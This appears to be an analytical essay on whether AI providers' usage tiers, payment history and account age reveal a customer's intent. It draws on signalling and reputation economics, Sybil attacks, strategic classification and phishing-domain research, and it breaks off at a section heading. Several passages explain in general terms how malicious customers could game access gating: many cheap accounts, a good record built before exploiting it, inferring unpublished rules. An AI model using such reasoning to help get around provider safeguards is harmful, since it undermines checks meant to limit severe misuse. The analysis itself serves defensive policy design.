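# Payment history and account age as signals of trust in access to riskier AI capabilities

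## What are usage tiers, and what do they unlock?

Companies that run AI models and sell access to them (providers) must decide how much each customer may use, and which models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide much of this with usage tiers, which are levels they assign to accounts, usually based on how much the account has paid, how long ago it first paid and how it has used the service. The spend threshold is the total an account must have paid to move up a tier, and tenure is the time since the account opened or first paid. Providers built these records to limit losses from stolen cards and floods of traffic. For a while, OpenAI also used them to decide which developers got its newest models, which raises the question of whether payment and tenure are evidence of what a user intends to do.

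### Accounts, limits and safeguards

Most people use these models through a chat application, either free or for a monthly fee. Usage tiers matter mainly for customers of the application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. The customer opens an account for an organisation, adds a payment method and creates an API key, a secret string that the software attaches to every request. The provider charges by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word.

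A usage tier belongs to an account, not a person. According to *Rate limits*, part of OpenAI's API documentation, the company sets limits for organisations and the projects inside them, not for individual users. An organisation may be one hobbyist or a software firm passing on requests from a million customers, but in either case the billing system assesses only one payer.

A rate limit caps the requests or tokens an account can send in a given time. On OpenAI's lowest paid tier, an account can send 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute to the company's strongest general models. A spend cap limits the bill. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a customer on the Start tier can spend up to $500 in a calendar month, and then loses API access until the first of the next month unless they get a higher limit. Neither limit changes what the model will do, so all else equal, an account allowed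 ten requests a minute gets the same reply to a request for help with malware as one allowed ten thousand.

Permission to use a particular model is a separate setting, and the model's safeguards still apply to customers who have it. These include refusals that the provider trained into the model, and classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content.

Two Anthropic models from June 2026 show the difference between access and safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, routes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos 5 and offered it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

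A usage tier could unlock more volume, a stronger model or fewer refusals. Going from 5,000 to 15,000 requests a minute is more volume, while getting a new reasoning model months before other developers is access to a stronger model. A user who gets Mythos where others get Fable has the same underlying model with fewer refusals. Capability gating means restricting who can have a model, a feature or reduced refusals that could do serious harm if misused. A rate limit alone is not capability gating, because a patient user can eventually get every request through.

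### When payment decided who got the new models

OpenAI first made major use of payment history to decide access with GPT-4, then its most capable model. Millions of developers had requested API access since March 2023. In July, *GPT-4 API general availability* opened access to existing developers with "a history of successful payments". OpenAI planned to admit new developers by the end of the month and then raise rate limits "depending on compute availability". The reasons it gave in the announcement concerned capacity, and it did not link payment history to good character.

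OpenAI later based five paid usage tiers on payment history. A developer copied the table of tiers from OpenAI's documentation into *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Tier 1 required $5 in payments. Tier 2 required $50 and at least 7 days since the first successful payment, tier 3 required $100 and 7 days, tier 4 required $250 and 14 days, and tier 5 required $1,000 and 30 days. Monthly usage limits rose from $100 at tier 1 to $5,000 at tier 4.

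In September 2024, OpenAI (2024) released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models trained to reason at length before answering. In the API, only developers in tier 5, the top usage tier, could use them, at 20 requests a minute. OpenAI (2024) began rolling out the full o1 model in the API that December, again starting with tier 5, and promised to extend access to other tiers. Tier 5 required $1,000 in spending and 30 days since a first successful payment, according to The Star's *OpenAI brings o1 reasoning model to its API* (2024).

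OpenAI probably limited API access to o1-preview to tier 5 developers to ration scarce capacity according to how much each customer had paid, rather than to keep a more dangerous model to people it trusted. On the day those developers got access, OpenAI also gave the model to every ChatGPT Plus subscriber, at 30 messages a week, and said it planned to bring o1-mini to free users. A company worried about what people might learn from o1-preview would be unlikely to release it that way. The API allows automated use and the chat application mostly doesn't, which could justify some extra caution about developers, but the limit of 20 requests a minute already dealt with automation.

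OpenAI later opened o1-preview and o1-mini to tiers 3, 4 and 5, with tier 5 limits of 10,000 requests a minute or more, according to help text that a forum user pasted into *Requesting o1-preview over the API*. The requirement for using one of the company's strongest models had dropped from $1,000 in payments and a month's wait to $100 and a week.

Only payments counted towards a usage tier. A developer who wanted o1 asked whether the $100 for tier 3 had to be used up, and the answer in *To unlock Tier 3, is it sufficient to fund your account* was that funding the account was enough. An account could therefore reach tier 3 without ever sending a request, and the provider would know nothing about its behaviour except that a card payment had gone through.

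A customer also could not pay $1,000 on the first day. In *O1 API access*, a developer still on tier 1 after almost a year of using the API found that the payment form accepted only amounts between $5 and $59. Another forum member recalled that the levels began as "trust tiers", a way to establish a record of good payments before anyone could run up large charges on stolen cards. Trust here means confidence that the money is real. OpenAI's own billing help supports this recollection. According to *What is prepaid billing?*, an account's "trust tier" depends on its usage and payment history and sets the largest balance it may hold.

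The threshold also sorted customers by the size of their business. The $1,000 bought credits, so a company with heavy traffic paid nothing extra to reach tier 5. A developer with light needs had to tie up money in nonrefundable credits that expire after a year. One tier 4 developer in the o1 thread could not justify the expense and decided to wait.

When o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, launched in early 2025, being in usage tiers 3 to 5 no longer guaranteed immediate access, according to a reply apparently from OpenAI's staff in *Usage Tier 3 access denied to o3-mini*. Established developers "known to be using the models in good ways" got access first. The writer declined to list all the criteria, citing safety and security. Unlike the tiers, this test considers conduct, but an outsider can't tell how OpenAI applied it or how well it worked.

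With o3, a stronger model of 2025, payment became one of two ways to get access. According to help text in *03 api access generates a 404 (Not Found) error*, tiers 4 and 5 had access, with some exceptions, and developers on tiers 1 to 3 could qualify by verifying their organisation. Under the old tier requirements, $250 and two weeks of history could therefore substitute for an identity check. This is an odd substitution, because a payment record shows that somebody's card cleared but doesn't establish who is asking, as an identity check does.

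### The tiers in late 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI cut its five paid tiers to three, named Build, Launch and Grow, according to its *Changelog*. They require $5, $100 and $500 in total credit purchases, and the top threshold is half what it was. The published rules no longer list a waiting period. OpenAI lists the same general models at every paid tier and varies only the volume. An account on Grow can send GPT-6 Astra forty times as many tokens a minute as an account on Build. OpenAI also says that model access and rate limits are separate, and that meeting a threshold "doesn't grant access to every model".

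OpenAI now requires separate approval for its riskier models, as it did for GPT-5.6 Cyber in August and for GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, in October. Its descriptions of the two programmes do not offer credit purchases of any size as a substitute for that approval. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* warns that even a customer who has passed an identity check may need a further review.

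Anthropic has gone further in separating tiers from payment. Under the old rule in *How can I advance my API usage to Tier 2?*, an account that had bought $40 of credits moved to Tier 2 automatically. The company now assigns tiers by "usage history and account standing", and it states in *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* that no deposit or purchase moves a customer up. The one exception is an organisation that links a Team subscription to claim monthly API credits, which moves to at least the Build tier so that the $500 of credit fits under its spend cap.

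New organisations, and those with little history, may start in Anthropic's Evaluation tier, which has lower limits than the standard ones. The limits rise automatically as the account builds a record, but Anthropic does not publish how much use or time this takes. Neither an outsider nor an honest customer trying to plan ahead can therefore calculate the cost of reaching higher limits, as they could with OpenAI's tiers.

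Google has kept the older design but lowered its thresholds. According to Google's *Rate limits*, an account reaches Tier 1 by linking a billing account, Tier 2 by paying $100 and waiting 3 days from its first successful payment, and Tier 3 by paying $1,000 and waiting 30 days. A 2025 version of that page required more than $250 and at least 30 days for Tier 2. Stephen and Babar (2026) announced the lower thresholds in March in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, saying they would let users with "a strong payment history" get higher quotas sooner. Upgrades also became automatic, whereas customers previously had to request them and pass an automated abuse check. Google still reserves the right to refuse an upgrade in rare cases, based on other factors that it does not name.

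Google counts spending on any Google Cloud service toward the total, so a firm that has paid $1,000 for file storage meets the Tier 3 threshold even if it has never sent a prompt to a Gemini model.

| Provider | What moves an account up | Waiting period | Monthly spending limit by paid tier | Earlier rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Credit purchases of $5, $100, $500 | None listed | $500; $5,000; $200,000 | $5 up to $1,000, with 30 days for the top tier |
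| Anthropic | Usage history and account standing | Not published | $500; $1,000; $200,000 | $40 of credits for Tier 2 |
| Google | Linked billing account; $100 paid; $1,000 paid | None; 3 days; 30 days | $250; $2,000; $20,000 to over $100,000 | Over $250 and 30 days for Tier 2 |

Spending is only partly separate from model access. New Google accounts start on a free tier that, according to Google's *Billing*, includes only "certain models", so a working payment method still widens the choice. Anthropic withholds fast mode, which speeds up a model's output, from accounts in the Evaluation tier. These are commercial distinctions and can hardly be called safety measures.

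Customers cannot get fewer refusals by spending more. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 at the same price per token. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe Mythos 5.2 as offering the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but only to organisations that the company has verified. A customer at the $200,000 cap who has not gone through verification gets Fable.

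### Which purposes concern intent?

The providers give largely the same reasons for their limits. OpenAI cites protecting against abuse, keeping access fair and managing the load on its machines. Anthropic cites preventing misuse, fraud and accidental overspending, managing capacity, and distributing resources fairly. Google's list is much the same but adds "unexpected charges".

Most of the reasons given for rate limits have nothing to do with intent. A bug in a well-meaning startup's code can overload a server as badly as an attack can, and a spending cap protects customers from their own mistakes. Fraud does involve intent, but only the intent to avoid paying. "Abuse" and "misuse" sound broader, but Anthropic does not define them in its account of rate limits, and OpenAI's example is a malicious actor who floods the API with requests to overload it or disrupt service. Neither company's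 reasons cover someone who asks a model for help with a pathogen, who might send only forty requests and pay on time.

Three kinds of risk are in play here, and a record that helps with one may be useless against another.

Payment records are best suited to managing the risk of unpaid bills. A fraudster can buy computing time with a stolen card and use it before the real cardholder disputes the charge. OpenAI removes credits equal to a disputed payment, but it can't recover computing time already used. The loss is financial, and the provider can limit it in advance. Where Google applies its short-term spending limits, a Tier 1 project can spend $10 in any ten minutes, so it would take a little over four hours at the maximum rate to reach its $250 monthly cap. A Tier 3 project can spend $200 in that time and would take nearly 17 hours to reach $20,000. It makes sense for a provider to require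 some undisputed payments, and to allow some weeks for disputes to surface, before raising its monthly exposure from $250 to $20,000.

High-volume abuse, such as spam or fake reviews, does its harm through quantity, since each message or review is trivial on its own. Distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk to train a copy, also depends on volume. Rate limits directly reduce these harms, because halving the volume roughly halves the harm from one account. OpenAI advises developers who build on its API to cap each user's usage for this reason, and to consider reserving bulk processing and automated social media posting for "trusted customers". Tiers help to the extent that abusers can't cheaply open more accounts.

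Rare, severe misuse is a different kind of risk from unpaid bills. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that Fable's safeguards were a response to fears of more advanced cyberattacks and easier development of bioweapons. Very few customers would attempt either, but one success could do more harm than all the bills a provider's customers ever leave unpaid, and no refund or chargeback process would limit the damage.

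Volume limits do little to stop a misuser who needs only a few good answers. At OpenAI's September 2026 price for GPT-6.1 Sol, $10 per million output tokens, the $5 needed to enter the Build tier also buys up to 500,000 tokens. That is about 375,000 words, minus any tokens the model uses for reasoning, and the account may process twice that many tokens in a single minute. Cyberattacks are a partial exception because software agents that probe many targets over many hours use far more tokens, so a low cap would slow them down.

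A spend threshold therefore works against this last kind of risk only if it provides evidence about the customer. It would do so if people who plan serious harm were less willing than ordinary developers to spend the money, wait out the month or leave a payment trail.

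## When is a payment record evidence of good intent?

Suppose that people who plan serious harm really are less willing than ordinary developers to pay and wait. How far a provider should then trust a paying customer depends on how rare malicious accounts are to begin with (the base rate), and on how much less often they pass the test. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds:

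odds after passing = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the number of benign accounts for each malicious one. The likelihood ratio is the share of benign accounts that pass, divided by the share of malicious accounts that pass. Passing is evidence of good intent if the ratio is above 1, evidence of bad intent if it is below 1, and no evidence if it is 1.

### A worked example

A hypothetical provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious, so the odds that an account is benign are 9,999 to 1. If 30% of benign accounts and 10% of malicious ones reach the provider's trusted tier, the tier contains 299,970 benign accounts and 10 malicious ones. The likelihood ratio is 3 (30% divided by 10%), so the odds that an account in the tier is benign are 29,997 to 1.

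Membership in the tier is real evidence of good intent, but requiring it shuts out 699,930 benign accounts along with 90 malicious ones, or 7,777 benign accounts for each malicious one. Every excluded benign account with a legitimate use for the capability is a false refusal. The tier also admits ten malicious accounts, and whether that is tolerable depends on the risk. A business with 300,000 customers can ignore ten who might not pay their bills, but any one of ten people who want help with a pathogen could cause a disaster, however low the average risk in the tier.

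Now suppose the attackers learn what the tier requires and 80% of them get in. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.375. The tier now holds 80 malicious accounts, about 1 in 3,750, compared with 1 in 10,000 among all accounts. Accounts outside the tier are now safer, at about 1 in 35,000. The tier still keeps out 20 attackers, so it is better than giving everyone the capability, but a lottery that admitted 30% of accounts at random would serve just as many honest customers and let in only 30 attackers.

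The strength of the evidence therefore depends mostly on whether something like 10% or something like 80% of attackers pass. A card thief, a spammer and someone planning a cyberattack face different obstacles to reaching the same tier, so their pass rates can differ, and the same payment record can have a different likelihood ratio for each.

### Who finds the threshold expensive?

Economists have a standard account of when a costly act reveals something about the person who does it. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell productive workers from less productive ones before hiring them. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else.

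If the employer requires 1.5 units of education, less productive workers would have to pay 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't get it. More productive workers would pay 0.75 for the same gain, so they do. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example. If the requirement is below 1, everyone gets the education, and if it is above 2, nobody does.

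In Spence's model, education separates the two groups only because it costs the less productive group more. Without that difference, Spence argued, everyone would invest in the signal to the same extent and the employer would learn nothing. Similarly, a spend threshold can reveal intent only if reaching it is less worthwhile for malicious customers than for honest ones. Both of Spence's groups get the same pay rise, so only their costs matter. But access to a dangerous capability may be worth far more to an attacker than to a developer, so the provider must consider benefits as well as costs.

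A spend threshold does little to make access more expensive for people with bad intent than for others, because the money buys usable service. Spence noted that education can have other returns, such as enjoyment, and that these count as benefits. Tokens are that kind of return, so heavy users, including spammers, pay nothing extra to meet a threshold like the one for OpenAI's old tier 5. If the threshold is $1,000, a student who needs $50 of tokens wastes $950 once the credits expire. Someone who wants a handful of dangerous answers also wastes about $950, which is more than a busy software firm loses but no more than the student does. A well-funded group will hardly notice the loss, so among light users the threshold mostly separates people by how much money they have.

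Spence also counted time and psychological strain as costs, and a payment record is more likely to be evidence of good intent when these are included. Paying with a card in one's own name makes it easier for investigators to work out later who asked for what, which should worry an attacker much more than a developer with nothing to hide. But it worries only those attackers who lack a card or account that leads to someone else. The deterrent also depends much more on the name on the card than on the amount, since a $5 payment leaves much the same trail as a $1,000 one.

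A customer can open an account long before needing it, although account age looks harder to fake because nobody can make a month pass faster. This makes it unlike a person's age, which Spence classed as an index (a fixed attribute) rather than a signal (something a person can alter), because it changes but not at the person's discretion. Waiting is easy for anyone who plans ahead, and having to wait may well be harder on a startup with a launch next week than on a patient attacker.

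By contrast, Spence's condition does hold when the risk is unpaid bills. An honest customer pays with their own money and only has to wait, while a thief has to keep a stolen card working as its owner has more and more time to notice. Spence pointed out that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not others, because it may be easier to acquire for people with one kind of ability but not another. A clean payment record can likewise be good evidence that the money is real but poor evidence of what the customer will ask.

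A test can leave good types worse off. If a tenth of the workers in Spence's example were less productive and nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average of 1.9. With signalling, the productive workers earn 2 but keep at most 1.5 after paying for their education. So when bad types are rare, good types may prefer not to be distinguished from them. This is a decent argument for lenient tiers where the risk is unpaid bills, since the provider can spread small losses across all its customers. It doesn't apply to severe misuse, where one bad customer can do harm too great to cover by charging everyone more.

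### Throwaway accounts

In Spence's model, each person is judged once. Online, a person with a bad record can often return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a community where members can change names freely. Each round pairs members at random. Two members who cooperate get 1 each, and two who cheat get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the record attached to each name.

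When names are permanent, members can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. This fails when new names are free, because a cheat can collect the payoff of 2, drop the old name and return as a newcomer with a clean record.

The community can respond by treating newcomers badly. Under a strategy that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate while established members sometimes cheat them, just often enough to make a fresh start unattractive. Honest newcomers suffer too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. If newcomers replace a tenth of the members each round, the community loses about 5% of the value of full cooperation to these dues. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which no member gains by acting differently)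 does significantly better.

Low limits on new accounts are a form of dues, which make an established account worth keeping. They don't reveal the user's character, and Friedman and Resnick are explicit that reputation in their model motivates good behaviour rather than signalling an underlying quality. Dues are therefore most useful against high-volume abuse, because a spammer needs accounts that last. They also stop a card thief from starting again at a high spending limit. They do little to deter someone who needs only one evening of answers and doesn't mind losing the account afterwards.

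An upfront fee for each new name could replace the dues, but the same fee is a smaller burden for the rich than for the poor. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which a unit of money matters a hundred times less to wealthy members than to poor ones. Cheating once gains a member 1 point, so the fee must be about 100 units to cancel that gain for a wealthy member. A poor member would lose 100 points by paying it and can expect only about 10 points from a lifetime in the community, so the fee would keep poor members out. They note that the best available fee will often exclude some people and still fail to deter the wealthiest. A spend threshold deters even less than a pure fee, since the customer gets tokens in return.

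"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favors having a trusted intermediary issue each person a single pseudonym per community, without revealing who holds it. Someone who was banned then couldn't return under a new pseudonym, and nobody would have to pay dues or fees. But someone has to check that each person gets only one pseudonym, and a payment card isn't enough for that because one person can hold several cards.

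The same weakness allows one person to run many accounts at once. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, which gave this problem its usual name, studied it in peer-to-peer networks, where computers rely on each other without a central authority. Suppose a network requires proof of a minimum amount of some resource, such as computing power, for each identity. An attacker with fifty times the minimum can then present fifty identities. If the network checks them at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resource for each check and present an unlimited number.

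A dollar spent on one account can't count towards another, so $50,000 gets at most fifty accounts past a $1,000 threshold. A minimum account age makes extra accounts hardly any harder to get, because they can all age during the same month. Douceur's proofs assume that no central authority vouches for identities, but a provider can act as one by looking for shared cards, addresses or devices. His result therefore doesn't mean that providers can't stop one person from using many accounts, but it does mean that they can't rely on the thresholds alone to do it.

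Sybil attacks matter most for spam, fake reviews and distillation, because fifty accounts have fifty times the rate limit of one. For severe misuse, a single account may be enough, although spare accounts would help an attacker continue after a ban or split a suspicious project into innocent-looking pieces. Sybil attacks also make the base rate harder to interpret, because the 100 malicious accounts in the worked example could belong to 100 people or to two.

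### Behaving well until it pays to stop

An attacker who has reached a tier can also keep appearing trustworthy for as long as it is worthwhile. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) analyses this kind of behaviour in a different setting, where a chain store faces possible competitors in one market after another. An ordinary store loses money on a price war and would rather share each market, but a few stores might benefit from fighting. Competitors can't tell which kind they face, but they can see how the store treated earlier rivals.

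The ordinary store fights early on, at a loss, so that later competitors will think it likes fighting and stay away. A little doubt about the store is enough for this to work. In one of Kreps and Wilson's examples, competitors think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store likes fighting, but still stay out as long as more than ten markets remain. The ordinary store starts giving in only near the end, when it has little reputation left to protect.

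For AI accounts, an honest customer takes the place of the real fighter, and a malicious customer takes the place of the ordinary store. The malicious customer pays on time and asks ordinary questions because honest customers do. The malicious customer stops imitating them when what they can take now is worth more than what the account could bring them later.

The model also shows that an observer learns nothing while both types are sure to act the same way. The likelihood ratio is 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the estimate unchanged whether the record covers a month or three years. In another of Kreps and Wilson's examples, competitors start by giving a 10% chance that the store is a real fighter, and ten more markets of the same behaviour would not change that. The estimate moves only in the last few markets, where an ordinary store might well give in. If the store fights a competitor in the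 third-to-last market, the estimate rises to 25%, and a fight in the next market raises it to 50%.

A good payment record is evidence of good intent to the extent that the customer passed up something tempting while building it. Someone who wants a dangerous capability faces no such temptation when paying invoices on a tier that offers nothing dangerous.

Other work on reputation describes the same sequence in settings closer to this one. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone with uncertain motives, and describes when it is in the other party's interest "to cash in on his reputation". Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise later models of advisers and firms, in which trust-building typically comes before exploitation.

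When is the wait worth it? Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, compared a store's loss from fighting now with its discounted gains later, and an attacker can make a similar calculation. Let G be the value of what the attacker can do once the account is trusted, and m the number of months it takes to get there. Let c be the monthly cost that the attacker doesn't recover in useful service. Let d be a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of anything a month away, both because the attacker is impatient and because the provider may close the account first. If the attacker would otherwise get nothing, waiting pays when

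dᵐ × G > c × (1 + d + d² + … + dᵐ⁻¹)

If the account costs $100 a month and d is 0.9, a one-month wait deters anyone whose prize is worth less than about $111. A one-year wait raises that threshold only to about $2,540. Someone who expects to make $50,000 from extortion would wait in either case.

The result is much more sensitive to d. If the provider caught half of all malicious accounts every month, d would be at most 0.5, and a year's wait would deter any attacker whose prize is below $819,000. A waiting period helps when something during it exposes bad accounts. For example, the owner of a stolen card may read a statement and dispute the charge. But nothing exposes an attacker who behaves exactly like an honest customer, so d stays high.

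The inequality applies to all three kinds of risk, but the provider controls G in only some of them. For unpaid bills, G is roughly the amount of service a customer can use before a payment fails. The provider sets that limit and can raise it slowly enough that building a good record and then defaulting is never profitable. For high-volume abuse, G is what an account earns before the provider closes it. A fake-review business may earn so little per account that modest costs and quick closures are enough to make it unprofitable. For severe misuse, G depends on what the attack is worth to the attacker, who may not be seeking money. A spending threshold that ordinary developers could afford is unlikely to exceed G in that case.

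Milgrom and Roberts also found that a reputation is worth more, and justifies more sacrifice, the more often its owner can use it. A business that makes its money from bulk abuse would therefore have reason to protect a good account for years, while someone planning a single attack has no reason to protect one once the attack is ready.

### Publishing the rule

All of these attackers need to know what the provider rewards. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) studied what happens when people have this kind of knowledge. They open with the example that children from homes with many books tend to do better at school. If a school announced that it admitted pupils on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody reads, and the number of books would stop predicting much.

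In the model, one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other sees the rule and may change their own characteristics, at a cost, before the first player applies it. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so people who would otherwise be rejected change whenever they can qualify at a cost of less than 2.

A provider could easily make the school's mistake. It might find in its records that accounts with $1,000 in payments almost never caused trouble, and make $1,000 the requirement for a riskier model. But those accounts belonged to people who had spent the money for other reasons. Once the provider announces the rule, the group also includes everyone who values access more than the extra cost. This is how the pass rate among attackers could rise from 10% to 80% without any change in the threshold.

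If a provider requires past payments to guard against unpaid bills, a customer who pays $1,000 only to satisfy the rule does little harm, because they have still paid the money, provided the card is their own. But if the rule is meant to guard against severe misuse, a payment made only to satisfy it is not evidence of good intent.

Hardt and colleagues call keeping the rule secret "not a robust solution" to gaming, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from who gets accepted. Anyone with several cheap accounts can do this by comparing which ones are accepted. Anthropic doesn't publish its criteria for moving up its tiers, which may keep its rule partly secret.

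Keeping the rule secret can even increase mistakes. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification*, modelled people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with how long people remember old rules. If each rule counts for 90% as much as the one after it, the decision-maker can make roughly ten times as many mistakes as with a public rule. This is partly because people who know they can't qualify have no reason to change anything, so the decision-maker sees them as they are, while people who are guessing may change anyway. The result weakens the case for secrecy but doesn't show that public tiers are safe. It assumes that some rule would classify everyone correctly even after they had responded to it, and there may be no such rule linking spending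 to intent.

Another response is to expect gaming and set the bar higher. Suppose the school wants families that own more than 50 books, and a place is worth the price of 30 books to every family. The school can demand 80. Families with more than 50 will buy any they lack, and families with 50 or fewer won't find it worthwhile. The rule again picks the right families, but many of them have to buy books they don't want. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this kind of cost to deserving people the "social burden", and finds that it grows as institutions adopt more cautious rules to protect their own accuracy.

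The higher bar works in the school example because a place is worth the same to everyone, whereas access to a riskier model is worth more to some people than to others. If access is worth $200 to a student and $20,000 to an attacker, any price high enough to stop the attacker will also stop the student. Raising a spend threshold could then make the likelihood ratio worse, because honest customers drop out first.

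Rules are harder to game when they depend on something an attacker can't change without giving up the attack. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much it would hurt a spammer to change each feature of a message. Removing a link to malware would hurt a lot, for instance, because the message would no longer do what the spammer wanted. A classifier that used these estimates beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the estimates were rough. A spending requirement doesn't interfere with an attack in this way, since someone who buys $1,000 of credits to qualify can still ask everything they planned to ask.

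## Do prices and card requirements reduce abuse of internet services?

Whether a charge deters malicious customers more than honest ones is partly an empirical question, and companies that sell domain names and cloud computing have faced it for longer than AI companies have. The most detailed evidence is about domain names, the addresses people use to reach websites, such as example.com.

### Cheap domain names

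Phishing sites imitate a bank or another trusted company to steal passwords. Security firms soon put each site on a blocklist, so the criminals have to keep buying new domain names. They buy them from registrars, companies that sell names under endings such as .com and .top, and they favour some registrars heavily over others. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2024) tried to find out why. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, paid for the study.

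The researchers started from 534,000 web addresses that three phishing feeds listed between August 2023 and January 2024. These belonged to 108,000 domains, many of them hacked legitimate sites. To isolate domains that criminals had registered themselves, the researchers kept only those that were at most 90 days old when blocklisted and that a registrar or registry (the operator of an ending such as .com) took offline within a month. That left 28,000 domains, and the researchers had prices and other sale details for 14,474 of them, from 31 registrars. For comparison, they sampled about 15,400 benign domains from the same months, weighted by each registrar's market share.

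The researchers then collected 73 features of what the sellers offered. Most concerned the sale, such as the price, discounts, payment methods and free extras. Others concerned checks on customers and how quickly bad domains went offline. To collect some of this data, they posed as customers and tried to open accounts with malformed phone numbers and to put the name "facebook-login-page" in a shopping basket. Two registrars refused the name. Another suggested on its website that the name would suit a secure and official login page for Facebook users.

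After merging overlapping features and dropping others, the researchers had 14 left, which they used to predict the number of malicious domains for each of 1,066 combinations of registrar and ending. They chose a negative binomial regression, which suits counts where a few cases tower over the rest. (One registrar's .top names made up 1,807 of the 14,474.) The model has the form

log(expected number of malicious domains) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₄x₁₄

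where each x is a feature and each b is its estimated effect. Because of the logarithm, adding 1 to a feature multiplies the expected number by eᵇ. For discounts, b is 0.40 and e⁰·⁴⁰ is about 1.49, so each extra dollar of discount went with 49% more malicious domains when the other features were equal.

| Feature | Number of malicious domains | Odds that a domain is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Discount larger by $1 | +49% | +1.3% |
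| Price lower by $1 | +6.6% | No significant difference |
| Restrictions on who can register | −63% | −19% |
| API for opening accounts or buying names | +401% | No significant difference |
| Email or phone check before purchase | −70% | No significant difference |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | +30% | No significant difference |
| Bank transfer accepted | −74% | No significant difference |

The 49% for discounts and the 6.6% for prices come from different comparisons in the same model. The 6.6% is for offers with the same discount and prices a dollar apart, while the 49% is for offers with the same price and discounts a dollar apart. So a discount seems to matter beyond the money it saves, perhaps because it draws attention to the registrar, or because registrars that use discounts to win new customers are lax in other ways. Prices for the malicious domains also varied more widely, from $0.78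 to $69, while no discount exceeded $12.95. The model assumes that each extra dollar has the same proportional effect across the whole price range, although going from $1 to $2 presumably matters much more to a phisher than going from $50 to $51.

The first model counts only malicious domains, which is a serious limitation. A registrar with a good API might have five times as many phishers simply because it has five times as many customers. The second model, shown in the last column of the table, avoids this problem. It covers 29,890 malicious and benign domains and estimates the odds that a given domain is malicious, with a separate baseline for each registrar and each domain ending.

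This is much closer to the likelihood ratio an AI provider needs, and most of the large effects disappear. Only discounts and restrictions still made a significant difference. A $10 discount raised the odds that a domain was malicious by about 14%. Restrictions, such as requiring an identity document or a local address, lowered those odds by 19%, so the odds that a domain was benign were about 1.2 times as high with restrictions as without. That is weak evidence compared with the likelihood ratio of 3 in the earlier worked example.

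The Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse* reports that malicious domains cost less on average than benign ones, at $4.71 against $8.62. But many honest people also buy cheap domains, and price adds little to a model's ability to tell the two groups apart once the model includes discounts, registrars and domain endings.

Even in the second model, the measured features account for just 11% of the variation in whether a domain is malicious. The figure rises to 47% only when the model includes unexplained differences between individual registrars and endings, so much of what attracts criminals to a registrar is apparently unmeasured.

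### From registrars to customers

ICANN later cautioned in *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (June 2025) that the 401% figure for APIs is a correlation with other factors held constant, not a standalone causal effect. It added that no single feature determines abuse. The features also describe what a registrar offers, so the data can't show whether a particular phisher used an API or paid in Bitcoin.

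Even if registrars that offer discounts have more phishing, customers who take a discount aren't necessarily more likely to be phishers, and those who pay full price aren't necessarily safer. The phishers at a discount registrar might be paying full price with stolen cards. A company can reasonably use results about registrars to decide what to offer strangers, such as whether to let software open accounts automatically, but these results are a much poorer basis for deciding which existing customers to trust.

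A comparison between registrars also can't show what would happen if all of them raised their prices, because criminals may simply move to cheaper registrars. Nosyk and colleagues describe a study by Liu and colleagues (2011) of what happened when China's registry raised the minimum price of a .cn name from about 15 cents to $10 and tightened its requirements. Spammers switched to other domain endings, so the changes reduced abuse of .cn names but may not have reduced abuse across the internet.

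The effect of identity checks on abuse depends on how well a registry carries them out. ICANN notes that Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both require them, but .dk reports little abuse while .cn remains among the most abused top-level domains.

Domain registrars also have rough equivalents of usage tiers. One of the registrars that refused to sell "facebook-login-page" to the researchers' new account still let an older account add such names to its basket. Nosyk and colleagues suggest that the registrar may be using reputation to stop attackers who open many accounts. If so, the policy makes older accounts more useful for impersonating Facebook. GoDaddy, another large registrar, now lets only customers with at least 50 domains use its API to check which names are available. It introduced this restriction after the period covered by the study's data, and the effect on abuse was still unknown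 when the researchers wrote.

### Making the fiftieth name expensive

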